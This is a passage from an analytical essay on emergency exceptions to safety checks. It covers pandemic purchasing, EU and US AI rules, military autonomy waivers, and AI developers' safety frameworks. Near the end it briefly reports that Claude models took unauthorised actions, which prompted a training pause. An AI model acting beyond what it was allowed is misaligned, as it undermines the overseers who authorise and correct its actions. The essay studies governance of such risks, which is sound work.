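Much of Britain's loss on protective equipment came from high prices and surplus stock, which in one case reached 104 months' supply. An extra copy of an AI model costs almost nothing, so buyers will not be left with a costly surplus of copies. The £10 billion total therefore doesn't indicate what a rushed AI deployment might cost.

Faulty masks could also sit in the Daventry warehouse until somebody inspected them, whereas a deployed model starts to influence decisions at once. To get the same protection, a hospital has to wait between installing a model and relying on it. During that time it can run the model on live data, record the predictions without showing them to staff, and compare them with what happens. The Michigan researchers needed little more than ten weeks of admissions at one hospital to collect 103 cases of deterioration. By then Epic's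 customers had used the index on about 40 times as many Covid-19 patients, so hospitals could have had an independent evaluation much sooner by pooling their results.

Testing an AI tool silently, with its alerts hidden from staff, also produces cleaner evidence of its accuracy. When staff act on an alert, they may save the patient, and the correct warning then looks like a false alarm. Reviewing a tool already in use can therefore be less informative than checking it before deployment, even with complete records.

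A bad batch of masks affects the people who receive it, but a flaw in a model can appear wherever the model runs, so people in a hundred hospitals may make the same mistake in the same week. One advantage of sharing a model is that a flaw found at one hospital can serve as a warning to all the others. But the wide range of results for Epic's index suggests that a good result at one hospital does not guarantee one at another.

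Inspection results go out of date sooner for AI models than for masks. A mask stays the same after inspection if it is stored properly, but a developer can change a model overnight, and even an unchanged model may become less accurate as patients and treatments change. An emergency approval that doesn't name a specific version of a model may therefore soon cover a version that nobody has tested.

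AI is easier to monitor and withdraw than masks when a company runs the model on its own servers. The company can log each use, watch for unusual results and switch the model off everywhere within minutes. British officials could not do this with equipment scattered across 58,000 sites. This control is the best argument for allowing AI exceptions that would be reckless for physical goods, but it has limits. Monitoring catches only errors that somebody can see, and the company loses control once customers can download the model and run it themselves. Switching off a model does not reverse the decisions people have already made with it, and customers who depend on a system may be unable to do without it, as the NHS found with its data platform.

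### The cost of waiting

Evidence from inquiries and lawsuits tends to make emergency exceptions look worse than they were, because auditors picked contracts that looked risky and campaigners sued over suppliers with suspicious connections. Hundreds of companies that delivered sound goods on time attracted no attention. The AI evidence is less prone to this problem, because the reviewers looked for every published model and Epic's index was worth studying for its wide use alone.

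Both kinds of evidence show more about the harm from acting too soon than about the harm from waiting, because investigators can count defective gowns but can't identify which patients would have survived if a useful tool had arrived a month earlier.

A simple calculation includes both kinds of harm. Suppose a test takes *T* days. Let *p* be the probability that the tool is bad, *H* the harm a bad tool does each day, and *B* the daily benefit of a good one. Waiting for the result loses an expected benefit of (1 − *p*)*BT* and avoids an expected harm of *pHT*. Going ahead is better if

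(1 − *p*)*B* > *pH*, or equivalently *p* < *B*/(*B* + *H*).

If a bad tool does three times as much harm as a good one does good, using a tool before it is tested makes sense only when the chance that it is bad is below one in four. The length of the test doesn't change this threshold, because a longer test increases the good lost by waiting if the tool works and the harm avoided if it is bad in the same proportion. A slow test alone is therefore not a reason to skip testing.

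This assumes that the test still happens after the launch and that somebody withdraws the tool if it fails. If launching early means that nobody ever runs the test, a bad tool keeps doing harm after day *T*, and the case for waiting becomes much stronger. *B* should measure only the improvement over the existing method, which for Epic's index may have been close to zero.

### How vaccine regulators saved time

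Regulators can sometimes avoid this choice by making the check faster. Normally, a medicines regulator starts work when a company submits a complete application. In a *rolling review*, it examines each set of data as soon as the company has it. The European Medicines Agency began a rolling review of the Pfizer–BioNTech vaccine on 6 October 2020, while the main trial was still running. It recommended approval on 21 December, three weeks after the formal application. A standard assessment can take up to 210 days, not counting the time a company spends answering questions.

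The regulators still required a full-sized trial, in which about 44,000 people took part and half received a placebo. Of the 170 who fell ill with Covid-19 in the main analysis, 162 had received the placebo and eight the vaccine, which put the vaccine's effectiveness at about 95%. The FDA had said in June 2020 that it would expect a vaccine to be at least 50% effective, so companies knew the standard before they had results. They also manufactured doses before they knew whether the vaccines worked, much as the Ventilator Challenge paid for parts before the designs had passed.

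Regulators accepted a shorter follow-up period, a median of about two months after the second dose, which left some risks to be found later. In April 2021 British regulators reported a possible link between the AstraZeneca vaccine and a rare type of blood clot, with about four cases per million doses. Even a trial of 44,000 people would probably have missed a risk that small, so continued monitoring was necessary no matter how long approval took.

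Vaccine developers had enormous funding, and the virus spread so fast that their trials soon recorded enough infections to analyse. An AI evaluation may have neither advantage, but its stages could still overlap. Evaluators could examine an early version of a model while its developers finish the product, or a hospital could run its tests while engineers install the software. However, people received the same vaccine that the trial had tested, whereas developers may change a model between an early evaluation and its release. Evaluators would still need to test the final version, but they could use the early results to decide which problems to check for.

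### Which lessons carry over

Lessons about evidence survive the move from masks to AI better than lessons about stock and prices.

| Lesson from pandemic purchasing | How well it applies to AI |
|---|---|
| A check can come after delivery if it comes before use | Well, but somebody has to delay use deliberately, for example by running the model silently |
| Arrange testing capacity before the emergency | Well, and testers also need access to data on outcomes |
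| Give every exception an end date | Well, but a major update should also end it |
| Keep a record of each use | Well, and software can do it automatically |
| Withhold payment until the goods pass inspection | Poorly, because the main harm may fall on people other than the buyer |
| Prefer established suppliers | Only in part |

British buyers had good reason to favour established manufacturers, which were more likely to have real factories and stock. Reputation is less useful for choosing an AI tool. Epic was a well-established supplier, but its sepsis model was much less accurate than advertised. A known company may be less likely to take payment and deliver nothing, but a hospital still needs to test each of the company's models separately.

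## Emergency exceptions in government rules on AI

The European Union and the United States have already written emergency exceptions into their rules on AI. Most are too new to have much of a record, so the best evidence about them is their wording.

| | EU: urgent use of a high-risk system | EU: urgent live facial recognition | US: waiver for a federal agency's AI | US: waiver for an autonomous weapon |
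|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Exceptional public security reasons, or an imminent threat to life or safety | Urgency, for one of a few permitted purposes | Compliance would raise overall risk or unacceptably impede critical operations | Urgent military need |
| Who decides | Police or civil protection authority | Police | The agency's chief AI officer | Deputy Secretary of Defense |
| What they can skip | Prior authorisation and a finished conformity assessment | Prior approval by a court or independent authority | One or more risk practices, such as testing | Most of a review by senior officials |
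| Time limit | Must request authorisation "without undue delay" | Must request approval within 24 hours | None, but the officer recertifies it yearly | None fixed in advance, but Congress learns the expected duration |
| Who is told | The regulator, then the European Commission and member states | The court or authority, and two regulators | The White House budget office and the public | Congressional defence committees |
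| What follows a refusal | Stop at once and discard all outputs | Stop at once and delete all data and outputs | Nobody outside the agency has to agree | Nobody outside the department has to agree |

European police may act first, but a regulator or court must then approve what they did. In the United States, an official inside the organisation grants the waiver and tells outsiders afterwards.

### A police force under Article 46

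The EU's AI Act treats AI as high-risk when it is used for certain purposes, including parts of policing. Before such a system goes into service, its provider must complete a conformity assessment showing that it meets the Act's requirements for things such as accuracy, data quality and human oversight. Article 46 of the Act allows a *derogation*, an exception to this rule under stated conditions.

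Suppose someone is posting letter bombs, and the police have new software that estimates who is most likely to receive the next one, but its provider has not finished the conformity assessment. If there is time, the police can ask the market surveillance authority, the national regulator that enforces the Act, to authorise the software for a limited period while the assessment continues. For police systems, this regulator is a data protection authority or a similarly independent body. If the police expect another bomb tomorrow, they can start using the software immediately and request authorisation during or after its use.

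If the regulator agrees, it informs the European Commission and the other member states, which have 15 calendar days to object. If nobody objects, the authorisation counts as justified. If anyone does, the Commission consults those involved and decides whether the authorisation is justified. If the Commission finds it unjustified, the regulator must withdraw it. The police can presumably keep using the software during the 15 days, because the article does not suspend the authorisation.

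If the regulator refuses, the police must stop at once and discard everything the software produced, including the list of likely targets, even if the bomber is still at large. This rule discourages officers from switching a system on in the hope of keeping whatever it finds. But the officers will still know the names, and it would be perverse to withdraw protection from somebody on the list. The article also does not provide for a sealed copy, so a later investigator may be unable to see what the police acted on.

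The most important condition, in Article 46(3), is that the regulator may authorise the software only if it concludes that the software meets the Act's substantive requirements. The police can therefore postpone a procedure, but the standard behind it still applies. British buyers in 2020 also kept the formal safety requirements for masks but accepted weaker proof that a mask met them. Article 46 guards against this by requiring a regulator to judge the proof.

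In this respect the emergency route is stricter than the normal one. Police who use it have to satisfy a regulator, whereas the ordinary conformity assessment for most police systems is an internal check by the provider.

A regulator may struggle to reach its conclusion quickly. If the provider has not finished its tests, the regulator must run its own or rely on incomplete evidence. A data protection authority may also employ few people who can judge a predictive model. Article 46 sets no deadline for the regulator's answer, and police who have already started using a system can apparently continue while they wait, so the exception would last longer if the regulator were short-staffed.

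The triggers in the article also depend only on the danger, not on whether the software will reduce it. Statewatch's *Automating Authority*, a critical study of AI in European policing and border control, objects that the Act's appeal to urgency assumes there is AI powerful enough to protect society from such threats, which Statewatch doubts. This objection doesn't rule out every urgent use, since software might usefully sort thousands of tip-offs without being especially powerful. But a police force should have to explain why the software would do better than its detectives.

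Hospitals cannot use Article 46 for AI in medical devices. They have to rely on the exceptions in medical device law, which resemble the authorisations that the British regulator granted for unmarked ventilators and tests.

### The 24-hour rule for live facial recognition

Article 5 of the AI Act bans police from using live facial recognition in public places, with three exceptions. They may use it to search for missing people and victims of crimes such as abduction, to prevent a terrorist attack or an imminent threat to life, and to locate suspects in certain serious crimes. A member state must first pass a law allowing this, and a court or an independent authority must normally approve each use in advance.

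In an urgent case, police can start scanning without approval, but they must request it within 24 hours. If the court refuses, they must stop immediately and delete the data, results and outputs. They can also start before registering the system in an EU database. Even in an urgent case, they must first assess the system's effect on fundamental rights, so a force that wants to be able to use the exception has to complete the assessment in advance.

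A 24-hour limit is much easier to enforce than "without undue delay", because anybody with the two timestamps can check it. However, it limits only the police and sets no deadline for the court's answer. A search of a railway station may be over in an afternoon, before the court refuses it, and deleting the data will not help a person whom officers have already detained. Article 5 offers some protection by forbidding decisions with adverse legal effects based solely on the system's output.

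### An exception that took effect before the rule

The ban on live facial recognition and its exceptions have applied since February 2025. The requirements for high-risk systems were due to follow in August 2026, but the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed them a few days before the deadline. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to uses such as policing, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products. The law firm White & Case explains in *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* that many of the technical standards and assessment procedures are still under development.

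The amendments did not postpone the exception in Article 46. Under *Article 113* of the European Union's AI Act, it has applied since 2 August 2026, 16 months before the police requirements it refers to. Until December 2027, the force in the example would not need the exception, because the Act does not yet require a conformity assessment for its software.

Systems already in service when the requirements begin will be exempt unless their design changes significantly, though those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. A police force that installs its software in November 2027 could therefore use it for more than two and a half years without the assessment, and without an emergency, a request or a finding by a regulator. Statewatch also points to an exemption until 2030 for the EU's own large databases. These transitional rules will probably excuse far more systems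 than Article 46 does, though some delay is reasonable because a provider cannot easily show compliance with unfinished standards.

### The national security exclusion

The AI Act does not apply to systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. This exclusion has no trigger or end date, and nobody has to authorise or report its use. It can therefore make an emergency exception unnecessary. If a government treated the letter bombs as a threat to national security and gave the software only to its intelligence service, Article 46 would not apply.

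The word "exclusively" is the main limit on the AI Act's national security exclusion. If police also use the software for ordinary law enforcement, the Act applies. Verfassungsblog's *The AI Act National Security Exception* (2024) explains that the EU's highest court distinguishes a serious, specific threat to national security from the general and permanent risks to public security. In practice the two overlap, and intelligence services increasingly work with the police. According to the same analysis, the exclusion arguably contradicts the court's earlier rulings, under which EU law still applies when a national security measure imposes duties on private companies.

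According to Verfassungsblog, the exclusion is nevertheless likely to have limited practical effect, because a company that sells to both kinds of customer would need two versions of its product. That may deter a small developer, but a company with a large intelligence contract could well afford a second version. Data protection law would still cover many of the excluded systems, particularly those that use personal data that private companies collected.

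### American agencies waive their own rules

The main American rules on government AI are in *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), memo M-25-21 from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House's budget office. The rules cover *high-impact AI*, whose output is a principal basis for decisions with significant effects on people's rights or safety. An agency must assess such a system's likely impact, test it before deployment and monitor it afterwards. The agency must also train the operators, provide human oversight, offer appeals where appropriate and collect feedback. If a system falls short, the agency must stop using it.

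An agency's chief AI officer can waive one or more of these practices for a particular system. The officer must first assess that system's risks in its context, then find in writing that compliance would increase the overall risk to safety or rights, or would create "an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations".

The first ground reflects the strongest argument for acting fast. A flood-warning model may be imperfect, but more people could die if an agency leaves it unused during a flood than if the agency skips a test. The second ground is much broader and does not require an emergency. An agency might invoke it only because it has too few staff to run the tests.

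The record-keeping is better than anything British buyers had in 2020. The chief AI officer cannot delegate waiver decisions, must report each one to OMB within 30 days and must reassess it if conditions change significantly. Agencies must also publish a summary of each waiver and its justification. Under OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting*, an agency that keeps a system off its public list must still disclose how many such systems have waivers and how many requirements it has waived for each.

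The rules are weaker on the decision to grant a waiver. OMB receives a report but does not have to approve the waiver, and the officer who grants it is also responsible for promoting AI throughout the agency. A waiver has no end date, though the officer must certify each year that it is still valid. If officers renewed 90% of waivers every year, the average waiver would last ten years.

An agency can also avoid the practices by running a pilot. The memo exempts pilots of "limited scale and duration" but doesn't specify a limit for either. The chief AI officer must certify each pilot, and people should be able to opt out where possible. In a real emergency, a small pilot might sensibly gather evidence while helping some people. But an agency that keeps extending its pilots could postpone the tests for a long time without granting a waiver.

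### Reclassified instead of waived

Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to put the practices in place or stop using their high-impact systems. The trade publication FedScoop contacted 28 agencies to see what they had done. Its article *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready* found that most of the agencies did not mention waivers and that the Department of Energy was one of the few using one.

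The department waived an independent review of a document-search tool at Los Alamos National Laboratory. It also classed the tool as not high-impact, which should have made the waiver unnecessary.

Other systems were no longer subject to the rules because agencies reclassified them or stopped deploying them. The Department of Energy changed two Microsoft Copilot products at Oak Ridge National Laboratory from high-impact to not high-impact, and the Environmental Protection Agency did the same with a records management system. The Department of Veterans Affairs withdrew four high-impact systems from use or moved them back to development, and reported on compliance for the 90 still deployed.

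Reclassifying a system can matter more than granting a waiver because it removes every minimum practice at once, with fewer formalities.

| | Waiver | Finding that a system is not high-impact |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides | The chief AI officer | An appropriate agency official, who notifies the chief AI officer |
| What falls away | The practices named in the waiver | All the minimum practices |
| Report to OMB | Within 30 days | On request |
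| Yearly certification | Required | Not required |
| Public summary | Required | Required |

The memo requires a written finding only for uses that it presumes to be high-impact, such as medical diagnosis or identifying criminal suspects. For other uses, an agency can decide without a written finding that the definition does not apply. The chief AI officer can revisit any classification but does not have to review them regularly.

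None of this shows that the agencies reclassified systems to escape the rules. An office assistant such as Copilot is rarely a principal basis for decisions about anyone's rights or safety, so the energy department may simply have corrected a mistake. To tell a correction from an evasion, an outsider would need to know what the system does and why the agency reclassified it, and can't learn either from the number of waivers. An agency with no waivers may be complying fully, or it may have classified its riskiest systems so that the rules don't apply to them.

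The departments of Transportation, Commerce, Justice, Homeland Security, and Health and Human Services had posted no updated lists to check when FedScoop reported, and they did not answer its questions. Homeland Security officers were using Mobile Fortify, a facial recognition app that counts as high-impact, to identify people they photographed. A partial government shutdown had limited the department's work for more than 50 days. Darrell West of the Brookings Institution, a think tank, did not accept the shutdown as an excuse, because agencies had known about the deadline for a year.

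European providers can also take a system out of the high-risk category based on their own assessment. They must still register it, but the 2026 amendments deleted the requirement to include a short summary of their reasons. That will save some paperwork, but outsiders will lose the information they would most need to question the decision.

### Autonomous weapons and "blockers"

M-25-21 does not cover AI in national security systems. For weapons that can select and attack targets without further human intervention, the main policy is the Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). Three senior officials must approve such a weapon before formal development, and three must approve it again before the armed forces field it. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), the Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive this review for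 "urgent military need".

The case for waiving the senior review is clear when a new kind of enemy drone is killing soldiers and the review would delay a response. But the directive already exempts some of the most likely responses. Weapons that intercept sudden attacks on bases, ships or vehicles do not need the review if a human supervises them and they target equipment, not people.

Breaking Defense (2023) reported that, as of 2019, no weapon had been required to undergo the review. Either no proposal had met the criteria or the department had waived the review for those that did. As with civilian AI, classification may therefore matter more than the waiver. *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) argues that the central problem is that people still disagree about what counts as an autonomous weapon.

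Congress has made waivers easier to trace. *Notification of waivers under Department of Defense Directive 3000.09*, part of the defence law for 2026, requires the Secretary of Defense to tell the defence committees about each waiver within 30 days. The notice must describe the weapon, explain the decision and state how long the waiver should last. An earlier provision, reproduced by AGORA, a database of AI laws, requires a regular report listing every lethal autonomous weapon whose senior review the department waived. The public may learn little from these reports because they go to committees and may include classified material.

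In January 2026 the defence department, now also called the Department of War (2026), adopted an AI strategy that made exceptions much easier to obtain. The department's secretary, Pete Hegseth, told staff to approach risk trade-offs "as if we were at war". The strategy lists testing, certification and security authorisations among the "blockers" to eliminate. It sets up a Barrier Removal Board, which meets monthly and can waive any requirement not set by statute. Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development* quotes Hegseth as saying that the department now treats such barriers as "operational risks".

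The board can act without an emergency. The strategy describes military AI as a race that will continue "for the foreseeable future". It sets no expiry date for waivers and does not require the board to report them outside the department. A 2026 law article, *Governance as a “Blocker”*, argues that the strategy turns oversight from a baseline into a "negotiable exception".

Hegseth has some reason to be impatient. A department that spends years approving software will send soldiers to war with obsolete models, and delay can kill people just as a faulty system can. But the strategy's general claim that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment" may hold for a tool that drafts supply orders but not for one that helps choose targets.

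The strategy also aims to put the latest models into use within 30 days of their public release, and makes this a primary criterion for choosing suppliers. Unless developers share a model before release, testers would have at most a month to test it. Directive 3000.09, by contrast, requires new tests when a weapon's system changes, for example through machine learning.

It is uncertain which policy would prevail. The directive is not a statute, so the board could apparently waive its testing rules, although the strategy does not mention the directive. The duty to notify Congress covers waivers "under" the directive, so the department might argue that it does not apply to a waiver from the board. Congress could settle the matter by writing the requirements into law. A U.S. Senate (2026) bill from Chris Coons and Jack Reed would establish requirements for reviewing and verifying autonomous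 weapons. If it passed, the board could not waive them. President Trump, however, directed the armed forces and national security agencies to adopt AI faster, as Weaver (2026) reported that June in *Trump orders military to accelerate use of artificial intelligence*.

### An urgent power that tightened control

Governments can also use urgent powers to restrict AI. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department used export controls, which limit what companies may supply to foreigners, to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models. The company restored them on 1 July. An executive order issued the same month called for a voluntary framework giving the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release, and disclaimed any licensing requirement. OpenAI also limited the initial release of its GPT-5.6 model at the government's request. If the government can also force a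 released model off the market, a nominally voluntary framework starts to work like a licensing system.

The withdrawal was not a use of break-glass as defined here, because it stopped a system instead of bypassing a check on it. But the government did act without some of the usual checks on its own power, because US export-control law exempts such decisions from the normal duty to consult the public and the normal route to judicial review.

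There is a good argument for such a power. If a released model turns out to be dangerous, irreversible harm could occur during a long hearing, whereas a company can quickly restore a withdrawn model. Mistaken withdrawals still do harm, because customers lose a service they may depend on and other developers cannot tell what would get their own models withdrawn. Unless the government publishes its reasons, outsiders cannot properly judge whether the danger justified the withdrawal, or whether anything changed before the models returned.

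## Emergency exceptions in AI developers' own safety policies

AI developers also set rules for themselves in *safety frameworks*, which are published policies on the tests and protections their models need before further training or release. A framework usually lists dangerous capabilities, sets a threshold for each, and specifies what the developer must do once a model reaches it.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI that speeds up AI research. In biology, for example, a model reaches the "High" threshold if it could meaningfully help a novice create a known biological threat. OpenAI may not release such a model until safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, meaning thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. At the higher "Critical" threshold, OpenAI also needs safeguards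 during development, and must halt further development until it has specified them.

OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group assesses the evidence and makes a recommendation, but the chief executive or a delegate decides. A committee of the board can review the decision, and the board can reverse it. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical review, objects that the sections on safeguards don't specify how sure the company must be that the safeguards work, so the framework "isn't much of a commitment". With a standard that loose, OpenAI may seldom need an exception to it.

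### From a rogue state to a rival company

Anthropic's first policy, published in September 2023, was stricter on paper. PC Gamer quotes Anthropic's statement that the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if safety measures fell behind. Anthropic could substantially loosen the restrictions only in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state developing AI so recklessly that it was about to cause a global catastrophe, and only if AI would be useful in stopping it. Anthropic would consult governments and make its case public as far as possible.

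Ordinary competition could not have met that test. In October 2024, the second version of the policy replaced it with a clause about rivals. Anthropic could now lower its required safeguards if another developer had passed, or was about to pass, a capability threshold without equivalent protections, creating a serious risk for the world. If Anthropic did so, it would acknowledge the overall risk from AI, including its own models, and press the US government to regulate. Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, welcomes the openness of this approach but says the clause relaxes commitments without improving protection.

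Anthropic restructured its policy in February 2026. The *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version that took effect in July, separates what the company plans to do regardless of its rivals from stronger measures it recommends to the whole industry. Anthropic says it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally", so it needs no exception to depart from them. It has replaced its 2023 promise to hold back except in an emergency with a promise to delay only under certain conditions.

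Those conditions concern "highly capable" models, which cross Anthropic's threshold for automating AI research. Anthropic will delay such a model if necessary when it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. It will also delay if its protections are weaker than those of competitors with such models and it has strong evidence that all of those competitors can show they have contained catastrophic risk. Neither commitment covers the most likely situation, in which several companies are close together and none is sure how careful the others are. Anthropic says it would still "strongly consider" pausing in that case.

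The current policy also has a procedure for going ahead despite high risk. Anthropic may argue that its models add relatively little to the danger that other companies' models unavoidably pose. It must then publish a comparison with competitors, explain the benefits of continuing, and describe its efforts to warn the public and encourage regulation.

| Policy | Trigger | Who judges | Notice | Way back to the original standard |
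|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2023 | Extreme emergency, such as a rogue state close to causing catastrophe | Anthropic, in consultation with governments | A public case, as far as possible | None stated |
| Anthropic, 2024 | Another developer passes a threshold, or is about to, without equivalent safeguards | Anthropic | Acknowledgement of the overall risk | None stated |
| Anthropic, July 2026 | Industry-wide risk is high, and Anthropic relies partly on the risk from others to justify going ahead | Chief executive and the official responsible for the policy; also the board and a separate trust if the argument plays a major role | A risk report every three to six months | None stated |
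| OpenAI, April 2025 | Another developer develops or releases a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards | Chief executive or delegate; the board can reverse the decision | Public acknowledgement, with no deadline | None stated |

The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* handles the problem less formally. It treats some protections as recommendations for the whole industry, because they may do society little good unless every relevant developer adopts them. It sets no trigger for departing from these recommendations and no procedure for announcing or reversing a departure.

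### When a rival's conduct matters

Anthropic argues in its safety policy that if one developer paused while others carried on without strong protections, the least careful companies would set the pace and the developer that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. It concedes that this situation has not yet arisen. In June 2026, according to Quartz (2026), the company made a similar point about stopping altogether, saying that a pause by a single laboratory would mainly change who leads the field.

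A narrower argument is that a filter prevents little harm if a terrorist can get the same help from a rival's unprotected model, and that it may still block harmless questions from biologists.

The strength of this argument depends on whether the two models would cause the same harm. Suppose a rival's model has a probability *q* of causing a catastrophe and a second company's model has an independent probability *p*. The second model raises the chance of at least one catastrophe from *q* to *q* + *p*(1 − *q*). If *q* is 10% and *p* is 5%, it adds 4.5 percentage points, compared with 5 if the rival did not exist. When the risks are independent, a competitor's recklessness therefore gives the second company almost no excuse.

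The excuse is much stronger when an attacker who fails with one company's model will use another's instead, which may be true of some kinds of misuse. The excuse is less plausible when the risk is that a model acts against its developer's wishes, because each company's models can go wrong in their own way.

OpenAI's policy deals with rivals' weak controls better than Anthropic's does. OpenAI may lower its safeguards only if doing so "does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm", which should stop it from weakening controls on its own model merely because a rival's are weak. Anthropic must explain why the benefits justify the risks, but its policy sets no such limit.

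OpenAI also has to "rigorously confirm" that the other developer has acted, so a rumour or forecast is not enough. It must acknowledge the change publicly, keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and share information to support that claim. Two companies could not each have more protective safeguards than the other, but every other company could still lower its safeguards to just above those of the least careful developer.

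OpenAI can also avoid these conditions because its Safety Advisory Group may consider the "baseline risk from other deployments" when deciding whether ordinary safeguards are sufficient. A rival's conduct could therefore influence an approval without OpenAI formally lowering its standard or acknowledging the change. OpenAI promises to publish its reasoning for major deployments, though it may redact or summarise it.

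OpenAI may change or remove the clause. It was rewriting the framework in August 2026, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026).

### Who decides, and when the exception ends

Critics can object that an exception based on competition may never end, because competition never stops. OpenAI's wording partly answers this by tying the exception to a particular system. But once another developer has released a dangerous model for anyone to download, nobody can recall it, so the exception could last indefinitely. If the rival later improved its safeguards, OpenAI would have to keep its own stronger, but nothing requires it to return to its original standard.

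Anthropic has to make its case again in each risk report. That is better than a single permanent decision, but renewal could become automatic unless somebody is prepared to refuse it.

A second objection is that the company that gains from the exception also decides whether to use it. Anthropic responds by requiring approval from its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body meant to protect the company's public mission, whenever the argument about other companies' risks plays "a major role". But the policy leaves questions of interpretation, which would include whether the role is major, to the Responsible Scaling Officer, an Anthropic employee. The policy requires outside review only if the trust requests it, or if the report covers a highly capable model and omits information that readers would need to judge the risk.

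Smaller departures need no trigger. Anthropic may depart from the protections described in a risk report if it tracks the change and reports it, generally in the next risk report. Reports can be six months apart, and each may stop its coverage 30 days before publication, so a departure that began just after one report's coverage ended might not be reported for about seven months. The policy calls for "a strong attempt" to prevent lasting changes from significantly increasing risk, but doesn't limit how long a temporary change may last.

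The threshold for automated research shows how much can depend on the company's judgement. One way to reach it is for AI to help double the pace of progress. In August 2026 Anthropic reported that progress had sped up by less than a factor of two. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that METR, an outside evaluator with access to the unredacted report, calculated a factor of 1.97 from Anthropic's figures. METR thought it plausible that the company had crossed the threshold by mid-July, though most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned against that view.

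On 10 November Anthropic disclosed in a stock market filing that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models. This was a cautious decision, because waiting for proof could mean acting too late. But Zinner notes that Anthropic did not say in the filing which models it had in mind or how much acceleration it expected, so outsiders could not check the forecast. A company could also use a forecast that outsiders cannot check to justify loosening its safeguards. Mengesha argues that companies have a reason to keep their triggers vague, since precise ones reduce managers' discretion and weaken the company's position in negotiations with regulators and competitors.

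### Changing the rule instead of breaking it

A developer can also avoid using an exception by amending its policy. On its policy page, Anthropic (2026) records that it once completed a round of tests three days after a three-month deadline. It then extended the interval to six months, saying that rushed tests were worse. In May 2025 it stopped requiring its ASL-3 security standard, a set of protections for more dangerous models, to cover sophisticated insiders, saying that the few employees capable of stealing a model did not significantly affect the risk. Eight days later it applied the standard to a model for the first time.

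Anthropic issued five versions of the policy between 24 February and 8 July 2026. Some changes strengthened oversight, such as one in April that gave the trust the power to request outside reviews. The board must approve every change after consulting the trust, and Anthropic must publish the new text by the day it takes effect.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, makes some of these promises enforceable. A large developer must publish a safety framework and comply with it, or face a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation. If it makes a material change, it has 30 days to publish the new text and a justification. The law does not forbid weakening the framework, so a developer could lower its standards and explain why up to 30 days later. A departure that the framework allows would presumably count as compliance, which gives companies a reason to write broad exceptions.

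New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and treats frameworks and changes to them in much the same way. *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, November 2026) reports that developers will have to disclose critical safety incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California, and will face fines of up to $1 million for a first violation.

These laws may not cover everything in the companies' better-known policies. Anthropic addresses SB 53 in separate compliance documents. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a Frontier Governance Framework explaining how it meets the new legal requirements, and it says its Preparedness Framework includes internal practices that go beyond them. Breaking a promise that appears only in the voluntary document may not count as violating the legally required framework. However, California separately prohibits materially false or misleading statements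 about how a developer manages catastrophic risk.

### A delay that the policy did not clearly require

Companies can also use their discretion to be more careful. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company would delay training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment (making the model behave as people intend). He said no specific incident or concern had prompted the decision (Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*). Anthropic also paused the general release of new advanced models (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*).

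Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) presents Anthropic's recent steps as voluntary and unilateral. Since April, Anthropic's safety policy has stated explicitly that the company may pause even when no commitment requires it. The company had gone public only 11 days before the announcement, so it had an obvious commercial reason to keep going. The delay is therefore good evidence against the view that developers will use discretion only to loosen their rules.

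Other pauses came earlier in the year. In August, OpenAI paused some work over safety concerns about its Astra model, days after Anthropic insisted that it did not need to slow down, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). This pause was less clearly voluntary, because OpenAI's framework called for a halt at the Critical threshold until it had specified safeguards. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed in September that the model met that threshold for cyberattacks.

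By then Anthropic had also paused some training after its Claude models took unauthorised actions. It moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026). Each reassigned team had to meet security criteria before returning to its previous work. None of the clauses that allow developers to lower safeguards includes a comparable test for restoring them.

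The November delay also weakens the argument that acting alone is pointless, since Anthropic did act alone. But a six-week delay is far from stopping, which Amodei still considers "both infeasible and undesirable". The delay's benefit will probably depend on what Anthropic does with the time.

The published policy does not clearly oblige Anthropic to delay its next model as well. Amodei has called for legislation that would block developers from training or deploying models above certain capability thresholds unless safety and security had improved to match. Under such a law, a company could not exempt itself because of a rival's conduct.

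## How to design a break-glass procedure for AI deployment

Organisations that want an exception to AI safeguards often judge their own requests. American agencies can waive their own tests, and OpenAI and Anthropic largely decide for themselves when to lower their safeguards. A break-glass procedure could be stricter and still fast, but legal scholars disagree about whether anyone should write emergency exceptions in advance.

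### Arguments about writing exceptions in advance

Oren Gross, a legal scholar, argued in 2003 that officials facing a grave threat may sometimes have to act outside the law. He said they must then openly admit what they did, and the public or its elected representatives decide whether to approve it. If the public refuses, the officials may have to make legal or political amends. This uncertainty should make them hesitate before acting. Gross believes the process can strengthen commitment to the law in the long run.

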